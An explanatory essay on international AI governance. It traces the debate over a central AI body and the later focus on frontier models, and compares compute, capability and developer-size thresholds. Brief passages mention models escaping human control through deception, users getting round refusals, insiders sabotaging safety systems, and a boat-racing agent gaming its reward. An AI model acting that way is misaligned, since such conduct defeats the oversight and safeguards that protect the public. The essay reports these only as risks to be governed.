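# From governing all AI to governing frontier AI: what the narrower object did to the case for a central international body

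## The 2019–2021 debate over a single global AI body

The international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of rules and institutions through which states and other actors try to steer a technology whose effects cross borders. One of the oldest questions in the field is whether a single international organisation should have authority over AI or many organisations should each handle the part nearest to their existing work. Between about 2019 and 2021, a small group of scholars debated this question, mostly for AI as a whole. From 2023, most proposals for a single organisation covered only frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a few companies build. Whether this narrower scope makes such an organisation easier to create, and what it leaves ungoverned, depends partly on how much the earlier debate had settled.

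The scholars borrowed their vocabulary from international relations. A regime is a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, written or unwritten, around which states' expectations converge in some area, such as trade. A regime complex exists where three or more regimes deal with the same issue, share some members and interact in ways that can cause conflict. Centralisation and fragmentation are two ends of a spectrum, which runs from a single umbrella institution with authority over an issue, as the World Trade Organization (WTO) very largely has over trade, to a patchwork of institutions that differ in scope, membership and often rules, roughly as in environmental protection. These definitions come from *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), a conference paper that looked for an answer in the history of other treaties.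 In the same vocabulary, a central body is a single international organisation with authority over the coordination, oversight or regulation of a given set of AI issues.

Which issues a central body should govern is a separate question. AI as a whole is a general-purpose technology like electricity. It spreads into most sectors of the economy and has no single use for a regulator to target. A central body could instead govern something narrower, such as large training runs, the computations in which developers produce a model by adjusting its internal parameters on data. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations such as additions or multiplications, so a rule can apply only to runs above a certain number of FLOP.

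### A failed panel and the first proposals

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. A United Nations University commentary suggested the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose assessments prepared the ground for the Paris Agreement, as a starting point for AI. *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence* (Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn, 2019) urged Switzerland to support a UN panel of this kind. Cihon and colleagues recount that the United States vetoed the Canadian and French plan at the G7 in 2019, and that negotiations over a replacement moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a smaller forum than the UN. A panel that assesses a technology requires much less of states than an organisation that regulates it, so the veto was a bad sign for any stronger body.

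Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018) had already made a stronger proposal in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, calling for a new intergovernmental body, the International Artificial Intelligence Organization. They argued that it had to be set up early because national rules for a cross-border technology would conflict, harming anyone subject to more than one of them, and because states that had adopted their own policies would find it politically damaging to withdraw them.

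Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed that a global AI body begin as an informal organisation that issues recommendations and standards. They compared hard law, meaning precise and binding obligations with a third party to interpret them, with soft law such as guidelines and standards, and found that AI gave reasons for both. Violations would be difficult to detect, and states would have much to gain from cheating as AI changed their relative power, which favoured binding commitments and strong oversight. But states would be slow to hand over authority on matters close to national security, and nobody could yet say which problems AI would raise. The organisation might move towards hard law later, as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had gradually turned into the WTO.

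A year later seven researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sent a larger scheme to the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation. Their submission, *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (Kemp, Cihon and colleagues), called for a dedicated and well-funded regime under the UN. It could be a specialised agency like the World Health Organization (WHO), a related organisation like the WTO, or a subsidiary of the General Assembly like the UN Environment Programme. They proposed that it include a coordinator to tie existing treaties together and promote new ones, an intergovernmental panel to report every three years, and a publicly funded research organisation to build AI in the public interest. Other interested groups would vote alongside states, as employers and workers do in the International Labour Organization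 (ILO). The researchers welcomed the Canadian and French panel but wanted it to cover weapons, which it left out, and eventually to become fully intergovernmental.

Other scholars preferred looser arrangements. Cihon and colleagues mention three: committees that coordinate existing actors, international technical standards, and existing instruments of international law. The camps overlapped a good deal, and their members were working through a design problem more than quarrelling. Cihon had written a report on the standards route in 2019, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who signed the submission to the UN, also co-wrote the survey of existing law that the conference paper cites on the decentralised side.

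### Six considerations

Cihon and colleagues presented their paper in New York in February 2020. They drew six considerations from the record of environmental, trade and security agreements. Two support a central body, two count against it, and two depend on how its founders design it.

One argument for centralisation was political power. An organisation with authority over the rules, norms and knowledge in a field has more influence over its member states and rival organisations. The WTO has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Without a central authority, treaties can work against each other for a long time. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, although they are potent greenhouse gases. Its parties resolved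 the contradiction only decades later, with the Kigali Amendment. Another argument was that, with a technology as uncertain as AI, a strong organisation could act on forecasts across the whole field.

Efficiency and participation also favour a central body. States that share one secretariat avoid paying for the same work more than once. Poorer states and civil society groups gain most, because they cannot afford to follow negotiations in many places at once. Environmental agreements are now so numerous that lawyers speak of "treaty congestion". In AI, the paper described meetings already taking place simultaneously around the world, and separate organisations each having to find scarce machine-learning experts.

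The first argument against a central body is the time it takes to build one. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, and trade rounds have grown longer as more countries have joined them. Talks on new technologies tend to be especially hard where a few states have far more at stake than the rest, or where private firms know much more than governments, and both conditions held for AI. While diplomats negotiate, the leading developers and states can change the situation in ways that a later treaty has to accept.

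A central body may also be brittle. It gives lobbyists one target instead of many, and critics accused the WHO of yielding to undue corporate influence during the 2009 influenza pandemic. It may adapt badly, as the ILO did when it tried to reform its procedures in the 1990s. If it fails in public, it can discredit better schemes that come later, whereas a patchwork fails to the same degree only if all its parts fail together. Cihon and colleagues did not think this weakness was inherent, since sunset clauses, periodic renegotiation and modular expansion can all reduce it. A patchwork can also be captured, because powerful actors are the ones who can afford to send people to every forum.

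The other objection is that international agreements tend to trade strict rules against wide membership. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement kept its legal obligations few so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The weaker terms applied to every party, and the United States later withdrew anyway. A looser arrangement lets reluctant powers join parts of an effort. Some scholars credit the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate with winning non-binding commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. In AI, the leading states were also those that had resisted rules on landmines and cyberwarfare. The paper concluded that a central body would probably have to choose between wide membership and strict rules, unless a critical mass of states could start with agreements on particular topics.

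Forum shopping, the practice of choosing whichever venue promises the best result, can help or harm. Rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property rights in trade from the UN Conference on Trade and Development to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing states. Campaigners against landmines used the same tactic to better effect when they left a stalled negotiation within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and obtained the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the mines. By 2020 opponents of lethal autonomous weapons were threatening to do the same. AI companies also had preferences among venues, and leading firms had joined an OECD expert group on AI but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority.

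The history of policy coordination is just as mixed. A single organisation can prevent conflicting mandates and give states an obvious place to meet. But separate organisations sometimes coordinate without one, and the WTO itself grew from the bottom up, out of the GATT and many smaller trade treaties. That took decades, with long periods of forum shopping and inaction. Defenders of "polycentric" governance, in which many centres of authority work side by side, add that variety lets institutions experiment and learn from each other. Cihon and colleagues found it unclear whether the bodies dealing with AI would organise themselves or work against each other.

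The evidence for all six is historical analogy, so its weight depends on how closely tariffs, greenhouse gases or landmines resemble AI. The paper also raised a more basic doubt, that the obstacle may be geopolitical, in which case changing the institutional structure would not remove it. The WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had American support, and perhaps only formalised existing power. States with a technological lead had broadly opposed both a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare, and a new organisation might add another layer to that conflict without settling it. The 2018 panel supports this reading, since its design hardly mattered once one powerful government had refused.

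The paper drew two recommendations from this. The first was that the value of centralising depends on the design. A well-designed central regime for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". The second was to watch and wait, since fragmentation would probably persist for now. Observers should measure how far the rules and aims of different bodies contradict each other, what steps those bodies take to work together, and whether they move into areas that no one yet governs, such as AI-enabled cyberwarfare. The OECD or a UN coordinating board could review the results regularly, and governments could then decide whether to centralise further.

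The second recommendation's forecast that AI governance would remain fragmented has held up. By 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), many observers expected overlapping institutions for particular uses and effects of AI, and the first report of the UN's own advisory body on AI, in December 2023, assumed there would be several. A commentator for the Council on Foreign Relations described 2025 as the year the debate turned from the ideal of coherence across borders to the reality of fragmented regulation. But Cihon and colleagues also wanted to know whether the fragmented institutions would fill the gaps between them, and their persistence doesn't show that they have.

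### How much of AI the scholars had in mind

Even before the later debate about frontier AI, Cihon and colleagues considered a central body that would govern only part of AI. They wrote that such a body could "carve out a subset of interlinked AI issues". It might cover high-risk applications, such as AI-enabled cyberwarfare, lethal autonomous weapons, other advanced military systems, or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), their term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Or it might govern what AI runs on, such as large-scale computing resources or software libraries. They called themselves "agnostic" about which of these was best and weighed centralisation in the abstract. They added that its advantages and drawbacks would probably vary with the design and would need fresh study once someone made a specific proposal.

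Cihon and colleagues also answered the objection, raised by some experts, that AI is a collection of different technologies whose risks vary too much between industries for any common regulation. They thought this important but not wholly convincing. "The environment" and "energy" have no exact boundaries either, yet governments run ministries for both. The comparison shows that an institution can exist even if the boundary of its subject is vague. It is weaker evidence that states would agree on the limits of an international body, because a national government can settle a dispute between its ministries by decree.

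The journal version of the paper, *Fragmentation and the Future* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), applies the same trade-offs to a narrower object, the possible development of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The two recommendations in its abstract are still general, and neither singles out HLMI as the right mandate for a central body. Maas addressed a similar object in his doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, submitted to the University of Copenhagen in September 2020. There he examined regimes for advanced and "transformative" AI, and asked whether comprehensive treaties or looser collections of informal institutions are more viable for governing it. He also distinguished six types of AI governance challenge, each with its own logic, rather than treating AI as one thing to regulate.

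Other authors of the period wanted to govern AI as a whole. Kemp and colleagues are the clearest case, because "comprehensive coverage" was one of the four objectives they set for their UN regime. They listed present and near-term problems ranging from military systems, cybercrime and computational propaganda to algorithmic bias, privacy and self-driving vehicles. Their long-term problems were mass unemployment, upsets in the military balance and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They wanted institutions to govern both sets of problems "in tandem", because how early problems are handled shapes later policies and technologies. On that argument, a body for only the most advanced systems would start with the wrong problems.

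Cihon, Maas and Kemp all signed this submission, so the same three people backed a comprehensive UN regime in 2019 and were deliberately neutral in 2020. They may have changed their minds, but the type of document probably explains part of the difference, since a proposal that covers every problem offends fewer readers at the UN than one that ranks them. In an online discussion of the submission, the executive director of the Cambridge centre said that the submissions he had worked on tended to summarise published work and make sensible, uncontroversial recommendations, partly to establish the researchers as trustworthy experts.

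Erdélyi and Goldsmith's scope was equally wide. They wanted one framework for "AI technologies", and the problems they mention include cryptocurrencies, personalised political advertising, medical diagnosis, predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Their 2020 revision, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, still argued for international coordination on AI-related challenges in general. But they never said that their organisation should regulate all the problems they listed. They gave it little power, left its purpose, its members and the issues it would regulate for later negotiation, and imagined that any binding rules might cover only selected aspects of AI.

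Two other works from the debate also address AI as a whole. A policy brief from the Global Solutions Initiative proposed that the G20, the forum of the largest economies, set up a coordinating committee for AI governance, and cited Cihon and colleagues in support of a more formal institution devoted to AI. *Mapping global AI governance* did not propose a body. It sorted existing initiatives by who drove them and whether they worked inside existing institutions, and found the beginnings of a regime in which international organisations were inclined to handle new problems within the frameworks they already had.

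### The mandate they left open

Cihon and colleagues favoured an adaptable, powerful institution with a "manageable mandate", but did not say what would make a mandate manageable. In their conclusion they named the definition of scope as one problem and called the design of a politically acceptable body "perhaps a more daunting one". That ranking is doubtful, because several of their six considerations cannot be judged until the scope is fixed. The trade-off between breadth and depth depends on how many states must join, and that number differs between a body for self-driving cars, which can be used in any country with roads, and a body for a weapon that few countries can build. The savings from a single secretariat also depend on scope. In 2020 the ILO, UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the international bodies for shipping and civil aviation were all doing some work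 on AI. A central body with a narrow mandate would leave most of that work with those bodies and give poorer states additional meetings to attend.

Calling governance fragmented assumes that the institutions involved deal with a single issue. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) rejects that assumption for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with human-like breadth of ability, and divides its governance into two partly separate spheres. The theory of regime complexes describes one of them reasonably well. The other, the strategic sphere, contains rival programmes, such as American export controls on semiconductors and China's drive for self-sufficiency, and has no overlapping regimes to merge or coordinate. If the division is sound, a conclusion about centralisation in one sphere tells us little about the other.

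Governing a narrow object can still have broad effects. Cihon and colleagues pointed out that rules on computing power or data would affect almost every use of AI, because nearly all progress depends on them. A body that governed only large-scale computing would have few things to inspect, but very many people would have a stake in its decisions.

HLMI, the other narrow candidate, had no settled definition, even in two texts by the same three authors. The 2020 paper defines it as machines that outperform human workers at every task and at lower cost. The 2019 submission sets a much lower bar: a system that performs as well as an average person on most cognitive tests and economically relevant tasks. A treaty that used the 2020 definition might take effect many years after one that used the 2019 definition.

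In their own summary of the case against centralisation, they warned about narrow mandates in particular. Under slowness and brittleness, they noted that advanced AI, especially HLMI, might quickly change the risks and carry them beyond the "narrow scope of an older institutional mandate". They suggested modular design and regular renegotiation as remedies, but both require states to agree again after the technology has changed and some states have gained more from it than others.

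## How frontier AI was separated from AI in general

Cihon, Maas and Kemp left open which part of AI a central body should govern. Later proposals adopted an answer from work on domestic regulation. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper published in July 2023 by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, proposed special rules for what it called frontier AI models. Its 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks and companies that build such models, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wrote mainly with the United States in mind. They offered only a few ideas about international institutions for later consideration, including a standard-setting organisation and trade agreements for AI products that meet safety standards.

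They defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. They did not think any model then in use had reached this level. But nobody could predict when one would, so they wanted regulators to assume that the next generation might, and to apply the rules before anyone had found a danger.

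Narrow models fall outside the definition, even very dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues cite a drug-discovery system that researchers set to look for toxic molecules. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new compounds predicted to be at least as toxic. Anderljung and colleagues thought targeted laws suited such a system better, because someone who builds one on purpose intends the harm or at least foresees it, which makes liability easier to establish, while the developer of a general model may not know what it can do.

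### Why these models seemed to need their own rules

Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for treating frontier models differently from other software. One was that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning. A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers use more computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved abruptly. Other researchers call these jumps a "mirage" produced by scoring answers as simply right or wrong. Anderljung and colleagues replied that people often care about all-or-nothing measures, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Their argument does not depend entirely on that dispute, because users also find new abilities in a model after its release. For example, asking a language model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems.

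Another reason was that safeguards on a released model are unreliable. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding phrasings that get around the refusals. Developers also often can't tell a harmful use from a harmless one, because the same writing skill can be used for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

The remaining reason was that models spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can make one. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted its parameters on several websites. Other developers can also reproduce a capability independently. DeepMind appears to have had a model better than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

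For these reasons, Anderljung and colleagues concluded that governments had to regulate the development and release of models as well as their use. Rules for particular sectors, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure, bind users whom a regulator can easily identify, but criminals are harder to identify. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements for developers, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. Its argument assumed that building a highly capable model would continue to require large resources. If millions of people could build one, the paper said, the best approach might shift towards regulating use and defending against attacks.

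The 2023 white paper also presented frontier regulation as one part of a wider policy, alongside urgent work on the risks of existing systems. Kemp and colleagues had called in 2019 for one regime to handle both sets of problems. The white paper separated them for practical reasons, without ranking the risks of existing systems lower.

### The Bletchley definition

The category entered diplomacy within four months, when the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and whose abilities match or exceed those of "today's most advanced models".

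The British definition resembles the white paper's, but it classifies models by how they compare with the most advanced ones, not by how dangerous they are. Under the definition by Anderljung and colleagues, a model that could help someone make a weapon remains a frontier model after better ones overtake it. Under the British definition, if "today" means whenever the definition is applied, the same model drops out of the category as soon as its rivals improve, although it is no less dangerous. If "today" means November 2023, the category grows every year until it includes quite ordinary models. Some contributors to the white paper preferred to define frontier AI by novelty, because a regulator can then decide which projects to cover without first judging how dangerous they are.

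The summit focused on two kinds of risk: misuse, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left out misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation. The government accepted that frontier models could cause these harms too, but considered them best handled through existing international processes and domestic policy. It mentioned work at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. Weeks before the event, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that critics found the scope too narrow.

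The boundary around narrow systems was less firm than the definition suggests. The introduction kept "specific narrow AI" with dangerous capabilities within the summit's scope, on the grounds that nobody knew how general the riskiest future systems would be. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the same summit, left out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Even so, the term was now part of an intergovernmental text, the Bletchley Declaration. According to the UK government's chair's statement, the participating countries had agreed "an initial mutual understanding" of frontier AI in that declaration.

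### Three ways to draw the line

A law that imposes duties on companies needs a more precise definition than a summit does. Anderljung and colleagues said their own definition was too imprecise for regulation. Lawyers expect a legal definition to cover neither too much nor too little, and to be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review that collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, adds that developers should ideally be able to tell in advance whether the rule will cover a planned model. Legislators have tried to meet these requirements with three kinds of test, often combined.

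#### Training compute

The simplest test is the number of operations used to train a model. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 operations (FLOP) as a possible threshold, which was perhaps more than any developer had used by then and would cost roughly $100 million or more in computing. Developers plan their training runs carefully, so they know beforehand whether they will cross it. The test also spares small companies and universities, which cannot afford runs of that size.

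The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which subject its provider to extra duties for models with systemic risk. The provider can contest the classification. These provisions have applied since August 2025.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set an interim threshold of 10^26 training operations for requiring developers to report to the government. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, so the order covered some narrow models that the white paper's definition leaves out. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the larger figure, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26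 operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also targets frontier models.

#### Tested capability

A capability test measures what a model can do, whatever its size. The European law has one underlying its FLOP threshold. The Center for Data Innovation points out that Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, with no fixed number. The European Commission can therefore designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities are equivalent. Like the Bletchley definition, this test still depends on how a model ranks against others. Neither the European law nor California's uses a demonstrated ability to carry out a cyberattack or design a pathogen as the trigger for regulation. California's law requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, but only once they are covered under other tests.

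Legislators have reason to hesitate before basing a law on a model's dangerous properties. A developer can test a finished model, but some of the dangers may arise during training, when nobody can measure its abilities well. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that such a law would reward companies for not looking for those properties. Anderljung and colleagues considered avoiding the measurement problem by regulating only models more capable than the best one already shown to be safe. They found this approach flawed too, because a new model may be smaller than the safe one and trained on less data, yet more dangerous because it uses a better algorithm.

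#### Developer size

The third test concerns the company. California's law places its heavier duties on a frontier developer whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The revenue test applies only to companies that also meet the compute test, so a rich company that has never trained a frontier model is outside the law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the main trigger for regulation. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They compare AI companies to banks. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a mistake in a bank's procedures can make a sound financial product risky overnight. Some risks in AI development similarly have little to do with any one model. A company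 might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and rules about models would not cover either failure.

A test based on revenue would miss a well-funded start-up that spends billions on training before it sells much, but a test based on research spending would cover it. Companies could try to avoid a spending test by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not expect this to work for long, because courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and the firms at the frontier are few and conspicuous. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities might spread to developers well behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer to it.

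The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, disagreed in comments on a policy report, where it judged that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, were for now preferable to thresholds based on the developer. Part of the disagreement is about what regulators need to see. They can count training runs and know their size, but to assess a company's procedures they must be able to examine the whole organisation. The choice would determine whether an international body monitors computing facilities or inspects companies.

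### One example under all three tests

Suppose a large company with $5 billion in revenue trains a very large general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A start-up then uses better methods to train a smaller model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and it performs as well as the large one on every test, including tests of cyberattack skill. The start-up has little revenue and spends $100 million a year on research. A small medical company trains a classifier that only looks for tumours in chest X-rays.

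| Model | Training compute | Tested capability | Developer size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large model | Caught in the EU and California | Caught | Caught |
| Smaller model of equal ability | Not caught | Caught | Not caught, unless a large developer builds it |
| Narrow medical classifier | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |

The smaller model is the difficult case because, if the tests of cyberattack skill are accurate, it is as dangerous as the large one, but only the capability test covers it. In Europe the compute presumption would not apply, although the Commission could still designate the model. If the large company had built it, a rule on developers would cover it too. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a real example, OpenAI's small o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 appeared. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either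 model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that o3-mini crossed 10^26 FLOP.

The classifier escapes all three tests, even though patients may die if it misses tumours. *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that a system with little compute in a sensitive setting may do more damage than a huge model that stays in a laboratory. Medical device laws and health regulators govern the classifier instead. A test based only on revenue could cover it by accident if a large medical company had made it. This is why California also requires the company to have trained a frontier model, and why Ball and Ramakrishnan count only spending on broadly capable systems.

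### Fewer models, with as many uses as before

Frontier models are general-purpose, so the shift after 2023 from governing all AI to governing frontier AI reduced the number of models and developers in question but not the variety of uses. Anderljung and colleagues note that developers offer these models to customers in every sector, through chatbots, through interfaces that other companies' software can call, or by publishing them. A few organisations make the models, as the UK government also observed, and many more build products on them.

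A regulator who delays or alters one frontier model affects every product that depends on it, most of which have nothing to do with weapons. Countries with no frontier developer still have schools, hospitals and companies that use the models. A central body for frontier AI, like one for large-scale computing, would bind few developers, but many governments would have an interest in its decisions.

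The change did avoid the need to write a rule for each use. Ball and Ramakrishnan show how large that task can be with HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025. It would have required companies to assess the risks of any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to services or employment. They argue that, read literally, the bill might have required an employer that advertised a job on social media to write such an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Rules on frontier models do not cover these decisions, even those that need a rule.

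### When the number and the danger come apart

A FLOP count is a proxy for danger, which is harder to measure. Laws often use proxies. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour, for example, is a proxy for safe driving. Some people drive dangerously at 50 and safely at 60, but police can enforce the number far more easily than an order to drive safely. A proxy becomes a problem when meeting it no longer serves its purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls this "misspecification". It takes the term from AI research, where a system rewarded for a stand-in goal may pursue it at the expense of the real one. In the best-known example, an AI system trained to score points in a boat-racing game went in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race.

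American export controls of the 1990s are the closest legal parallel to a FLOP threshold. The government wanted to keep powerful computers from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons, and it defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The threshold was 195 MTOPS in 1991. Ordinary computers soon reached it, so the government raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 85,000 by the end of 2000. By then engineers could link many uncontrolled machines into a cluster faster than most supercomputers, so no threshold would have worked, but the government kept the MTOPS controls until 2006.

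A compute threshold for AI training can come to cover too many models and miss capable ones at the same time. As computing power becomes cheaper, more ordinary models cross the threshold. As algorithms improve, models below it can do what once required much larger ones. Between 2017 and 2021, according to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard set of pictures fell from $1,000 to $5. How quickly these trends weaken a threshold for frontier models is a separate question.

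Ball and Ramakrishnan describe another change that the early proposals did not foresee. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performed better when it had more computing power after training to work through a question, and a limit on training compute does not count that extra power. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that regulators can count training compute consistently. Developers now use perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of training compute on later stages that once took about 1 per cent, and they often use one model to generate training data for another. Lawmakers have to decide whether the computation used to generate that data counts, and whether a developer must count compute twice when a run fails and restarts. Two jurisdictions with the same threshold could decide these questions differently and so cover different models.

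The word "frontier" can mislead in the same way as the number. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* points out that a model might pose severe risks without being highly capable or even a foundation model. Courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge's understanding of "frontier AI" may differ from an engineer's. Company size is also a proxy, and it works only while the dangerous models come from large companies.

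The usual remedy is to keep updating the proxy. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that a compute threshold should not be an end in itself and needs a mechanism for updating it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating the rule's purpose in its text, so that courts can use it to interpret the threshold, and regularly reviewing whether the threshold still serves that purpose. The laws differ in how easily they allow updates. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts the European Commission's power to amend the thresholds itself, as algorithms and hardware improve, with California's law, which requires only an annual reassessment.

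A treaty would be harder to correct than either. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred its parties from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so it was never "in orbit" under the treaty. The United States responded by extending its early-warning systems, and the Soviet Union did not agree to an explicit ban on such missiles until 1979.

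## The case that a narrower object makes a central body workable

A treaty on AI as a whole would have to cover almost every government and large company in the world, because almost all of them use the technology, while a treaty on very large training runs would have to cover only the organisations able to carry them out. Supporters of a central body for frontier AI therefore argue that most of the difficulties Cihon and colleagues found in 2020 came from the breadth of the object. They argue that with a narrower one, states could found the body sooner, give it stricter rules and staff it with people who understand the technology.

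### From a few developers to strict rules

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that international governance of frontier AI could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A company can manage only one or two frontier training runs a year, because each run takes months and uses a large part of the company's computing power. On these figures, an international body would have five to twenty runs a year to examine.

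Training frontier AI takes expensive, physical inputs. OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-2, and Belfield thinks another increase of the same size is possible by 2030. A run on that scale would need hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when he wrote. It would also need about five gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of the largest nuclear power plants, and a company could hardly hide a site that size.

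The chips also come from very few suppliers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that restricts nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield concludes that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material. He counts today's suppliers, though, and doesn't measure how hard it would be for a new one to enter.

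The companies and chipmakers are in a few countries, but the case for an international body depends on where the harm falls. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the use of AI products and the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders, so a country with excellent rules can still suffer from a model that another country failed to regulate. They add that the geopolitical value of AI gives each government a reason to regulate its own developers lightly. An agreement could weaken that incentive if each government could see that its rivals were also keeping to the rules.

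An organisation for all AI would need staff who specialise in cars, medical devices, policing, advertising and weapons, while one for frontier AI would mainly need people who can test general-purpose models and examine large data centres. Such people are scarce, but several governments already employ some in AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. When Belfield wrote, the international network of these institutes included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union's AI Office. Overseeing five to twenty training runs a year is a plausible version of the "manageable mandate" that Cihon and colleagues wanted.

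If only a few countries can host the dangerous activity, an agreement can be strict without being universal. An opinion article, The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5. These figures are rough and cover all AI computing, of which frontier training is only a part. If they are anywhere near right, an agreement among these three would cover about 95 per cent of the capacity, which is more than any three parties could cover in an agreement on greenhouse gases or landmines.

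### The four institutions of Ho and colleagues

Ho and ten colleagues turned this reasoning into designs for institutions. They worked at universities and at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies that a frontier body would oversee. They listed eight functions that might need an international institution. Four concern science and access: conducting safety research, building expert consensus, developing frontier AI and distributing it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. They grouped these functions into four possible institutions.

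| Institution | Functions | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC); the scientific panels on biodiversity and ozone | Little research to assess; political pressure on experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, support states in applying them, perhaps monitor compliance and control inputs | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO); IAEA; Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Persuading states to join; keeping pace with the technology; setting the scope |
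| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and give more countries access to it | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance; the Global Fund; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading dangerous capabilities; poor infrastructure and training in the countries it would serve |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research on a large scale | CERN (particle physics); ITER (nuclear fusion) | Getting access to companies' models; drawing safety researchers away from them |

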